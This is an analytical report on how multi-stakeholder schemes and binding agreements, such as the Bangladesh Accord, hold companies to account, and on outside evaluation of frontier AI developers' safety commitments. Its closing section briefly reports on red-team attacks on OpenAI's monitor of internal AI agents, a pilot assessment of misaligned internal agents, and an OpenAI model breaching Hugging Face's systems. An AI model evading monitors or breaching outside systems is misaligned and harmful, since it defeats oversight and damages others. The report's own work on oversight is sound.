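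The board has 21 members: nine from governments, six from companies and investors, five from NGOs, and a chair. A motion needs 13 votes, including a third of each group. If all five NGO members and the chair support a reform, they still need seven of the other 15 votes. In practice the board expected consensus, so the NGOs had to persuade everyone.

They also had little time to do it. The papers for an average meeting in 2018 ran to 326 pages, and NGO members had other jobs. They spent much of their half-day preparation meetings working out how to respond to other groups' proposals. Board members often negotiated over late-night drinks at the hotel, and many NGO representatives missed these conversations, particularly those who didn't work in English.

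In 2016 NGO members got the EITI to review how it handled complaints. Almost three years and ten committee meetings later, it had put more information online and created a complaint form in English. This account comes from MSI Integrity, which isn't neutral because it had given free advice on the reform. It acknowledges that NGOs won other changes, including rules on disclosing contracts and the real owners of companies.

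More staff and better translation would have helped the EITI's NGOs, but neither would help a board member who can't see the evidence. The NGOs on the Global Network Initiative's board had votes when the board cleared Yahoo in 2016, but they apparently knew nothing about Yahoo's email scanning.

The Fair Labor Association also depends on companies' dues, so an NGO director who votes to expel a brand is voting to cut the budget for inspections. One brand's dues may not matter much when dozens of companies pay. But if five AI developers shared the cost of a scheme equally, expelling one would remove a fifth of the scheme's income and end its access to that developer's models. The directors would know this even if the developer never threatened to leave.

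Companies sometimes threaten to leave, as brands did during the talks that led to the Fair Labor Association. The brands got what they wanted, and the unions left. Extra seats for the unions wouldn't have made the brands stay.

### Who fills the seat

The people a scheme is supposed to check may also influence who represents civil society. MSI Integrity found that governments were involved in selecting the NGO members of the EITI's national groups in seven of the 15 countries it studied. The EITI was created to tackle corruption, including by governments, so this undermines the point of having those members.

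Paying NGOs to attend can cause similar suspicion. Members of the national groups in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could receive up to $6,000 a year for going to every meeting, several times the average income there. Other local NGOs wondered whether some members had joined for the money. But without such payments, only well-funded NGOs could afford to take part.

Research on food schemes raises the same concern. SPECTRUM's *Multistakeholder initiatives in the global food system* reports that 11 organisations had direct ties to five or more schemes, and that about half of these were multinational companies or bodies they funded. *The rise of multi-stakeholderism* found that executives of multinational companies held 72% of the board seats in schemes involving makers of ultra-processed food, with Unilever alone holding 20. That study picked schemes in which the industry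 took part, so its figure is weak evidence about multi-stakeholder schemes in general. Neither finding shows how the boards voted, but a company with seats on many boards can learn what each is planning, which gives it an advantage over a small NGO that may struggle to keep up with a single board.

### Forty-five schemes in 2017

*The New Regulators?* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, is the closest thing to a census of these schemes. Over two years, researchers identified 45 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards in more than one country. Two people separately recorded each scheme's features from its website, and a third settled any differences.

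On 17 of the 43 boards with usable figures (40%), one group had at least twice as many seats as any other. This figure counts dominance by any group, not only companies. NGOs were the largest group on 18 boards and companies on 16, but the most lopsided boards favoured companies. In three schemes, covering toys, palm oil and forestry, companies had at least four times as many seats as any other group, and no voting rule offset this.

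Ten of the 45 schemes had no power to sanction members that broke the rules, so NGOs on those boards couldn't vote to punish a company however many seats they held. Of the 41 schemes that checked compliance, only 15 published results for individual members.

The database can't show whether seats prevent capture, because 43 of the 44 boards with known membership included both companies and NGOs, which left almost nothing to compare them with. The researchers also relied on what the schemes published about themselves and didn't check whether schemes with the power to expel members ever used it.

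The Equator Principles, which are not in the database, have no NGO seats and are the only one of the four older schemes that lets members carry out their own reviews. This fits the idea that NGOs influence a scheme's first rules, though banks differ from clothing brands in many other ways.

### Forty schemes judged unfit

By 2020 MSI Integrity had concluded that the "grand experiment has failed". Its report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, covers 40 schemes, including the Global Network Initiative, the Fair Labor Association and the Forest Stewardship Council. MSI Integrity started from patterns it had noticed over a decade of work, which included 129 interviews with affected people in Cameroon and the Philippines, and then tested those patterns against the schemes' policies and other research. Outside experts reviewed the drafts, and 21 of the 40 schemes responded to an invitation to check the data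 about them.

The result was six "insights":

| Insight | An example of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The schemes have been influential, but their influence and credibility are waning | Several NGOs had left individual schemes |
| NGO seats don't offset companies' power | Only 13% of boards included affected people |
| Many standards are weak or narrow | Only one of eight supply-chain schemes required a living wage within a fixed time |
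| Monitoring is inadequate | None of 20 schemes had rules covering the full range of obstacles to reporting abuse, such as reprisals |
| Victims lack an effective remedy | Almost a third of schemes had no grievance mechanism |
| There is little evidence of benefits | Only five of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years |

Of the 40 schemes, 27 had a grievance mechanism, and most of the other 13 required their members to have one instead. The 2017 database recorded a channel for outside complaints in only 18 of 45 schemes, but it used a different definition and a slightly different list of schemes, so the two figures don't show that schemes improved.

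Most of this evidence concerns how the schemes are designed. Design can show what a scheme is unable to do. For example, a scheme without the power to sanction can't expel members. But design is a much poorer guide to what a scheme achieves, because a board with strong powers may never use them, and a company may fix a problem that no rule required it to fix. MSI Integrity acknowledges that schemes can perform better than their procedures suggest.

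The study also couldn't show what would have happened without the schemes. It lists disasters and abuses at certified sites, such as tea estates in Sri Lanka where some workers took home as little as $0.14 a day after deductions. These failures are serious, but a list of them can't show whether certified sites were better or worse than others. The studies of forests and bank loans did make that comparison and found benefits in some places and none in others. The conclusion that these schemes can't reliably hold companies to account is therefore well supported, but evidence on whether they protect people at all is limited.

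The method also hides differences between schemes. MSI Integrity abandoned or refined any insight that didn't apply to a significant number of them. That is reasonable for describing a whole field, but it won't identify the features that make one scheme better than another. Judy Gearhart, who spent 12 years at the labour scheme Social Accountability International, agreed with much of MSI Integrity's criticism but thought it should have distinguished more between types of scheme.

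### Two replies

The Fair Labor Association objected that MSI Integrity had started from a "faulty premise" by treating voluntary schemes as a permanent substitute for government. The association said it had never tried to be one and that it also wanted stronger regulation.

That's a fair description of its aims, and MSI Integrity also argued that the schemes should not replace regulation. The disagreement is over whether the schemes give governments an excuse to do less. MSI Integrity found that at least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights referred to multi-stakeholder initiatives. These mentions show that governments took the schemes seriously, but they don't prove that any government dropped a law because of the schemes.

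The Association also described itself as a forceful advocate for better labour laws, but Gearhart found supply-chain schemes "largely silent or disengaged" on legal reform. There is recent evidence for the Association's claim. In November 2026 it urged Punjab's minimum wage board to announce new rates and called for transparent wage-setting in Bangladesh. But lobbying for better laws doesn't address Anner's criticism of how the Association's own checks deal with union rights.

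Bennett Freeman made a broader defence of multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs) in October 2020 in *Time to Bury MSIs?*, published by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Freeman had led the creation of the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights (a scheme for oil and mining companies), co-founded the Global Network Initiative, and sat on the boards of the Fair Labor Association and the EITI. Freeman argued that all four were imperfect first steps that went as far as seemed possible at the time, and that they should reform rather than close.

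Freeman acknowledged, among other things, that the Fair Labor Association was weakened by having no trade unions on its board and that the schemes' direct impact was hard to demonstrate. But Freeman claimed that all four had "highly developed accountability mechanisms". This overstates the accountability of the Voluntary Principles, which, according to the 2017 database, relied on companies' own reports. The claim is much better supported for the Fair Labor Association, which had published factory reports, and the Global Network Initiative is in between.

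Amelia Evans, who ran MSI Integrity, answered Freeman in *Rethinking MSIs*, an interview with her colleague Teddy Ostrow. She accepted that outside pressure and more money might bring small improvements, but thought three decades of trying was enough. She also saw a risk of weak schemes undermining the law. A proposed European law would have limited companies' liability if they followed recognised industry standards, presumably including those set by multi-stakeholder initiatives.

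Freeman compares the schemes with having nothing, while Evans compares them with binding rules. A scheme can easily be better than nothing and still worse than binding rules. Settling the argument would require evidence on whether these schemes delayed binding rules or helped to bring them about, and neither side offers much.

### NGOs and the people they speak for

These schemes are meant to protect people such as farm workers, villagers near a mine and dissidents whose emails a government wants. Those people rarely sit on the schemes' boards, and MSI Integrity found no board on which they had a majority. Schemes generally expect NGOs to stand in for them, though they didn't elect the NGOs and can't vote them out. Evans points out that most of the NGOs involved are large international or capital-city organisations, and that few would claim to represent affected communities.

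NGOs may also want different things depending on how close they are to the abuses. At the EITI, NGOs from member countries, especially repressive ones, were more reluctant to suspend a country for abuses, because membership gave local activists some protection and funding. NGOs from richer countries tended to want to set a strong precedent. According to MSI Integrity, this disagreement contributed significantly to a delay of almost four years in suspending Azerbaijan. Either side may have been right, but activists in the suspended country would bear most of the consequences.

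Affected people also know things that NGOs and auditors don't. In 2017 MSI Integrity interviewed workers at a Philippine clothing factory that held the highest certificate from Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production, a garment industry scheme. The workers said managers had coached them to lie to auditors and threatened to close the factory if they voted for a union. They later held a union election, and the factory shut within weeks. Union officers said that when it reopened, it took back 200 of the 400 workers, none of them union members. This is the workers' account, but a board that never hears from workers has to rely on the audit alone.

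Giving a worker one seat wouldn't solve all these problems. That worker would have to read the same stack of papers as the NGOs, with less help, and could still lose every vote. As Evans puts it, "voice does not equal power". MSI Integrity also hasn't shown that schemes with affected people on their boards get better results. It argues for including them mainly on the basis of interviews and the plausible idea that people will report abuses more readily through a system they helped to design.

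Deciding who should have the seat is harder for AI companies. A factory worker is often both the victim of an abuse and the best witness to it. At an AI company, the staff know whether managers rushed a safety test, but a disaster would mostly hurt people outside the company, who don't have that knowledge. An employee on the board therefore wouldn't represent the public. MSI Integrity suggests that schemes affecting almost everybody concentrate on the groups most at risk. For a model that can break into computer systems, those might include hospitals and companies like Hugging Face, whose systems an OpenAI model has already breached.

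## What makes a company correct what a review finds?

By June 2026, inspectors had confirmed the repair of 81% of the 156,325 safety faults they had found in 1,773 Bangladeshi garment factories, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The council runs the inspections under a binding contract between clothing brands and trade unions. A factory that refuses to make repairs is supposed to lose the business of every brand that signed, and the unions can take a brand to arbitration if it neglects its duties under the contract. None of the four older schemes gives outsiders that much power over a member.

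### Four kinds of pressure

Publicity costs little, but it works only if the company is named, outsiders can understand the fault, and the audience's opinion matters to the company. It can also lead a third party to act. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) cites research finding that, after campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok, Indonesia's government raised minimum wages and workers' real pay rose a lot.

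The threat of losing customers works only if the customers know about the fault and act together. Otherwise the company can sell to someone else. Russell Athletic gave in after about 110 universities dropped it. Boudreau also cites a study of Gap's suppliers, in which a failing audit grade improved compliance when it came with a threat of fewer orders.

A contract needs a duty specific enough to breach and someone with the right, money and will to enforce it. In an Equator Principles loan, only the lenders can enforce the environmental covenants, and they also want the project to keep earning. Companies can also refuse to sign. IndustriALL, a global union federation, reported that more than 100 brands renewed a similar safety agreement for Pakistan in January 2026, but that four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they would not.

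A law can bind companies that never volunteered for a scheme, but only if officials enforce it. In 2013 Bangladesh required every factory with at least 50 workers to set up a safety committee. By mid-2017 only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government supervision had done so, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*. But the state has powers that no voluntary scheme has. In July 2026, for example, the government's factory inspectorate stopped production at three garment factories over concerns about the safety of their buildings, as Singsit (2026) reported in *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*.

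### The Bangladesh Accord

Labour groups were negotiating a binding safety agreement with brands in 2011. Gap helped write the text, then announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its factories itself, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people, according to the International Accord, which oversees the current agreement. The original *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is dated 13 May, 19 days later. The disaster put pressure on brands to sign, and they could do so quickly because much of the text had already been drafted.

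The Accord bound its signatories for five years. Its steering committee had equal numbers of union and company members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee appointed a chief inspector who worked for neither side, and it could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year into a common fund, depending on how much it produced in Bangladesh.

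If an inspector found a gate that managers could lock across a factory's fire exit, the report went within two weeks to the factory's managers, its safety committee, any union there and the brands. The inspector then had at most six more weeks to publish it, along with any repair plan. The factory had to remove the gate by a deadline. If it refused, every signatory that bought from it had to warn it and eventually stop buying.

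The Accord published the names of factories but kept secret which brands bought from each one. Workers could therefore compare a report with the building they worked in. They can't do this with the Fair Labor Association's reports, which don't name the factory.

The brands also had to negotiate terms that made repairs affordable for their main suppliers, or help find the money another way. They had to make factories keep paying workers for up to six months during a closure for repairs. If a brand failed in these duties, a union could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

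*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that by March 2018 the Accord's inspectors had found 131,953 faults in 1,621 factories and confirmed that 97,235 of them, or 74%, had been repaired. They had also found 50 factories so close to collapse that workers had to leave temporarily. In 2013, 97% of factories had exits with lockable or collapsible gates, and 96.5% had fixed this by 2018. The Accord cost about $11 million a year, or roughly $6,800 per factory.

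Most of the work was late. In late 2017 the Accord still expected the "vast majority" of factories to finish by May 2018, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord admits major safety concerns remain*. In March 2018, 1,247 factories were behind schedule, and 823 lacked fire alarms and detectors that met the standard. Some of the backlog arose because new factories kept joining.

These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how many repairs factories would have made anyway. But many big buyers had monitored their suppliers for years before Rana Plaza, and nearly all the factories still had those gates. It's hard to believe the owners would have removed them by 2018 without the Accord.

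### Two arbitration cases

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations that had signed the Accord, began cases against two brands. According to IndustriALL, the cases concerned whether the brands had made suppliers carry out repairs on time and had negotiated prices that let the suppliers pay for the work.

The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018, two months before the hearing. The terms of the first settlement are confidential, as the law firm Freshfields noted. The second was worth $2.3 million, one of the largest sums a brand had paid to fix dangers in its supply chain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement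 with multinational brand*. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had met the terms of their settlements.

The unions got money for repairs, and other brands learned that the arbitration clause was usable. But the process took two years, a long time for workers to wait for safety measures such as fire alarms. Because both brands settled, no tribunal has decided what a brand must do to make repairs "financially feasible".

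That duty may be the hardest to enforce. Anner surveyed 223 Bangladeshi factories, not all of them covered by the Accord, and found that the average price per garment fell by 8% and profit margins by 13% between 2011 and 2016. A brand that pushes down the prices it pays factories while demanding new fire doors makes its own safety programme harder to carry out.

### After the factory owners got seats

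Brands and unions have renewed their contract several times. The current version is still legally binding, and 300 brands have signed it, more than ever before. However, the inspections are now under different management.

In 2018 factory owners who had lost customers under the Accord challenged it in court, and the government threatened to shut it down. Brands and unions agreed in 2019 to hand over the inspections in Bangladesh to a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Unions had held half the seats on the Accord's steering committee, but they hold a third on the council's board, and factory owners and brands hold the rest.

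The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo written with two other labour groups, argues that this change weakened the sanctions. The council cut off 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. It had introduced an extra grace period for factories, on grounds that included "willingness/cooperativeness".

Fewer expulsions might also mean that fewer factories deserved expulsion. The groups behind the memo have campaigned on this issue for years, and two of them are observers on the Accord's steering committee. Their evidence on exports is harder to dismiss. At least 44 of the 57 factories the council had cut off were still shipping clothes more than 60 days later, and 13 of them were shipping to brands that had signed the Accord.

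A 2019 bargain helped make these exports possible. The Accord used to cut off all of an owner's factories as soon as one was expelled. It gave up this power in return for a promise that the factory owners' associations would withdraw an expelled factory's customs permit within four weeks. Where the groups had full data, the associations took more than 13 months on average. The council was then supposed to cut off the owner's other factories, but it never did.

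Boilers were another weak point. The council took on boiler inspections in December 2020, but four years later it had not completed them at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. In January 2025 a boiler that the council had never reported inspecting exploded at one of its factories, HDF Apparels, and injured at least 30 people.

It has since moved much faster. Pressure from unions and labour groups led it to hire 27 more engineers, and by June 2026 it had inspected boilers at 1,302 of 1,387 factories. It had found critical faults in 641 boilers, all of which had been repaired or shut down by then. Factories reported fixing 73% of all boiler faults, but inspectors had confirmed only 13% as fixed. Regular follow-up visits had begun only a year earlier, so the gap doesn't mean that the factories were lying.

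The council's overall repair rate of 81% is higher than the Accord's in 2018, so the change of management did not stop repairs. But almost 30,000 faults still have no confirmed repair. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report June 2025* (2025) shows that only 646 of 1,875 factories had fixed every fault found at their first inspection. Inspectors found 39% of all the faults on later visits, so a factory that passes once may not stay safe.

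Serious accidents still happen in the industry. *Textile factory explosion kills nine in Bangladesh* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a gas cylinder explosion killed at least nine people at Pretty Composite Textiles in September 2026. *12 sustain burns in boiler explosion at Gazipur garment factory* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that a boiler explosion burned 12 people in Gazipur on 3 December. These accidents count against the council only if it was responsible for the factories.

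### The companies' own scheme

Several American retailers refused to join the Accord because it involved unions and binding arbitration. Walmart, Gap, Target and others instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which ran from 2013 to 2018 and had 29 member companies. Like the Accord, it inspected factories and required repairs, and a factory that refused lost all the members as customers.

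| | Accord, March 2018 | Alliance, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Brands and unions equally | Companies |
| Factories | 1,621 | 600–700 over its term |
| Faults corrected | 74% | 93% |
| Factories cut off | 96 | 178 |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |

The Alliance's results come from its final report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) summarises. They look better than the Accord's, but the Alliance had nine more months and fewer than half as many factories. It also expelled a much larger share of its factories, which by itself raises the repair rate. Suppose 100 factories start with the same number of faults, and 80 of them fix 95% of their faults while the other 20 fix half. The overall repair rate is 86%. If the scheme expels those 20, the rate rises to 95% without any further repairs.

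Still, the company-led Alliance was willing to punish suppliers. The big difference was who could punish the brands. If Walmart had paid a supplier too little to afford a new staircase, no union could have taken Walmart to arbitration under the Alliance.

### Boudreau's trial

The best evidence on what the Alliance achieved is a randomised trial of its programme for safety committees. The law requires these committees to bring together equal numbers of workers and managers to look for hazards, investigate accidents and recommend improvements, but many existed only on paper.

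Boudreau worked with the Alliance in 2017 and 2018 on 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Of these, 41 were chosen at random to start the programme straight away, and the other 43 had to wait. In the first group, the Alliance trained committee members, approved each committee's plan, and checked for six months that the committee was carrying it out. Factories that repeatedly failed to send proof moved closer to suspension. Researchers visited each factory at the start, after about five months, and after about ten.

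At the second visit, 56% of the factories in the programme had done at least one risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others, according to J-PAL. The programme factories also scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of compliance with the committee law and 0.16 higher on an index of physical safety and safety awareness. The second difference is small. If factories' scores followed a bell curve, it would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15–16% at the 62 factories with usable records. Wages, employment and productivity did not measurably change.

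The gain in compliance lasted until the third visit, but by then the gain in safety was no longer statistically significant. That may be because the waiting factories had started to prepare for their own turn. Badly managed factories hardly improved, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs, so pressure alone may not help a company that doesn't know how to fix its problems.

The Alliance helped fund the study but had no right to review or block it. The trial is good evidence that companies can make their suppliers obey a law that the state barely enforces. It can't show whether the Alliance was better or worse than the Accord, because all 84 factories were Alliance suppliers and already faced its building inspections. It also can't show whether the programme saved lives, since nobody died at any of the factories during the study.

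### Should the findings be public?

Companies usually argue for confidentiality by saying that people speak more freely in private. Some evidence supports this. Research that Boudreau cites found that workers report fewer injuries when they are more likely to be punished for reporting them. In the trial itself, clinic visits fell while injuries recorded in factories' official registers rose slightly, probably because the stronger committees recorded more of the minor ones. A newspaper that ranked factories by recorded injuries would have ranked the improved factories lower.

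Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. The Global Network Initiative worries that disclosure could endanger companies' staff in authoritarian countries, and a detailed account of how testers got past an AI model's safeguards could help the next attacker. These risks justify removing a name or a method, but rarely the whole finding. Companies also fear that if they show legal advice to an assessor, they will lose the right to keep it out of court. An assessor can often avoid this problem by examining what the company did rather than what its lawyers thought of it.

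The main argument for publication is that customers, workers and campaigners can't respond to a fault they don't know about. Publication also lets outsiders check the scheme itself. The Clean Clothes Campaign and its partners compared the council's public records with customs data and discovered that expelled factories were still exporting. Public reports don't have to end cooperation. Factory owners disliked the Accord, but they let its inspectors in because they would have lost their customers if they had refused. A voluntary reviewer would have less leverage over an AI company, which could simply not invite the reviewer back.

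However, publication isn't always necessary. The worst polluters in the Gujarat trial cut their pollution without it, because the regulator saw the reports and could shut the polluters down. The case for publication is strongest where no such regulator exists. It is also stronger for faults that an inspector can find independently than for mistakes that come to light only if staff report them.

A scheme can also publish some information and withhold the rest. The Global Network Initiative publishes its verdict but keeps the evidence private. That is enough for readers who trust the reviewers, but other readers can't spot an error like the one that may have occurred with Yahoo. The tribunal in the Accord cases published basic facts and redacted versions of its orders, but kept the brands' names secret. Lawyers could learn that unions can bring such claims, but shoppers couldn't find out which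 brands the unions had accused.

A scheme could also give the company a private deadline to repair a fault and publish the fault if the company misses it. The company then has a reason to repair the fault quickly, whereas it has less to gain from hurrying once the fault is public. Similarly, the Accord's inspector could publicly name factories that were slow to make repairs. A private deadline works only if someone other than the company confirms the repair and nobody can quietly extend the deadline, as the council did with its grace period. Immediate dangers can't wait for a deadline, and the Accord's inspector had to warn the factory's managers, its workers' representatives and the unions of them at once.

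A reviewer can also report confidentially to a regulator. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission relied on an assessor's largely secret findings when it accused Meta of breaking its privacy order. Confidential reporting protects sensitive details and can still hurt the company, but the public has to trust the regulator to act. It may not, as Bangladesh's unenforced law on safety committees shows.

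For faults that a company can fix within weeks, the best default seems to be a private deadline, along with a full report to a regulator if publishing the details would be dangerous. The four older schemes offer little direct evidence for this because none of them has tried combining the two.

### Were buildings an easy case?

An inspector can photograph a locked gate at a fire exit, a builder can price its removal, and a second inspector can confirm that it is gone. Few owners will publicly defend keeping it locked. Many company promises are harder to check and more expensive to keep.

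Bangladesh's garment industry made much less progress on other problems after Rana Plaza. Anner found that the real value of the minimum wage fell by 6% between December 2013 and early 2018, and that violations of union rights rose by 12% between 2012 and 2015. These figures aren't a fair test of binding agreements, because the Accord didn't cover wages and dealt with union rights mainly where they affected safety. Within those limits, the Accord got some illegally dismissed workers their jobs back.

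Even for buildings, factories made the easy repairs first. By March 2018, nearly every factory had dealt with its gates, but about half still lacked adequate fire alarms and detectors. Faults that are easy to see can also go unrepaired for years. The gates were plainly visible in 2012, when brands were running their own checks. Boilers are just as visible, but boiler inspections barely started until unions and labour groups pressed for them.

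Some faults at an AI company would resemble the gates. If the company skipped a required test or left a security hole open, an assessor could say exactly what was wrong and later check that the company had fixed it. A decision to release a model on weak evidence would be much harder to correct. The company could argue that the evidence was good enough, and the remedy might be a delay of several months while its competitors carried on.

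## Who checks frontier AI companies' safety commitments now?

In 2026, outside evaluators worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. The companies choose their evaluators, can refuse requests for data, and keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Neither the EU's code of practice for AI models nor California's AI law requires a company to hire an outsider to check whether it followed its own safety framework.

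### Who reviews each company

| Developer | Outside reviewers in 2026 | Who can change the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI | METR, Redwood Research, and on-site assessors in a pilot since November | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | METR, in a pilot in February and March | Google |
| Meta | METR, in the same pilot | Meta |

Anthropic gives outside evaluators the most access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can ask its evaluators to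 leave.

Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to a Ukrainian report by Sizov (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better for the assessor than those of the Global Network Initiative, where the company must approve any non-public information in the report.

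METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. METR (2026) also lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

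Outsiders have seen less of Google DeepMind and Meta. Both took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils review what to do when a model reaches a dangerous capability, and Google itself can revise the framework.

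Most of this work tests how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards hold up, and very little of it checks whether companies keep their commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes third-party assessment with the same emphasis. It presents assessment as a supplement to a company's own testing, in which outsiders can confirm results, challenge the company's claims and bring expertise it lacks. An assessor could do all of that thoroughly without checking whether the company had paused when its framework required it to.

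The Global Network Initiative does not fill the gap either. Google, Meta and Microsoft are members, but it has no mandate to review their safety frameworks. Its first four rounds of assessments did not cover Anthropic or OpenAI.

On 29 September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*), as well as Anthropic. The signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of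 accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, given the pledge on outside auditors, but a company can meet that pledge while choosing both the auditor and the question to be examined.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The worry is that if models do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can make them safe. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting the threshold in the policy's July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a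 plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how close Anthropic was. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

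*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented", but it had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through the review, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company that can cancel part of its own review has a lot of control over the result.

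Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

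METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check most of that evidence. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its broadest conclusions and list in general terms what it had seen but couldn't describe.

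Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic has a better argument for secrecy than most companies do. If AI research is going too fast, a report explaining how Anthropic sped up could make the problem worse. But that information is also commercially valuable, so an outsider can't tell which redactions Anthropic would have made for safety alone. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

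The October announcement allowed redactions only in narrow categories, but for the November assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This is probably because METR had started work two months before the announcement.

Another METR review, published on 20 October, had more restrictive formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. The two cases suggest that the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, since a company has little to redact if the reviewer has seen little.

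### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the 186-page August 2026 edition, it disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also said in the report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

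METR had the private version, which was less definite. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

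The public sentence was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But it would have led readers to think Anthropic was comfortably short of its threshold, when the company's own staff thought it might already have crossed it. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the discrepancy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

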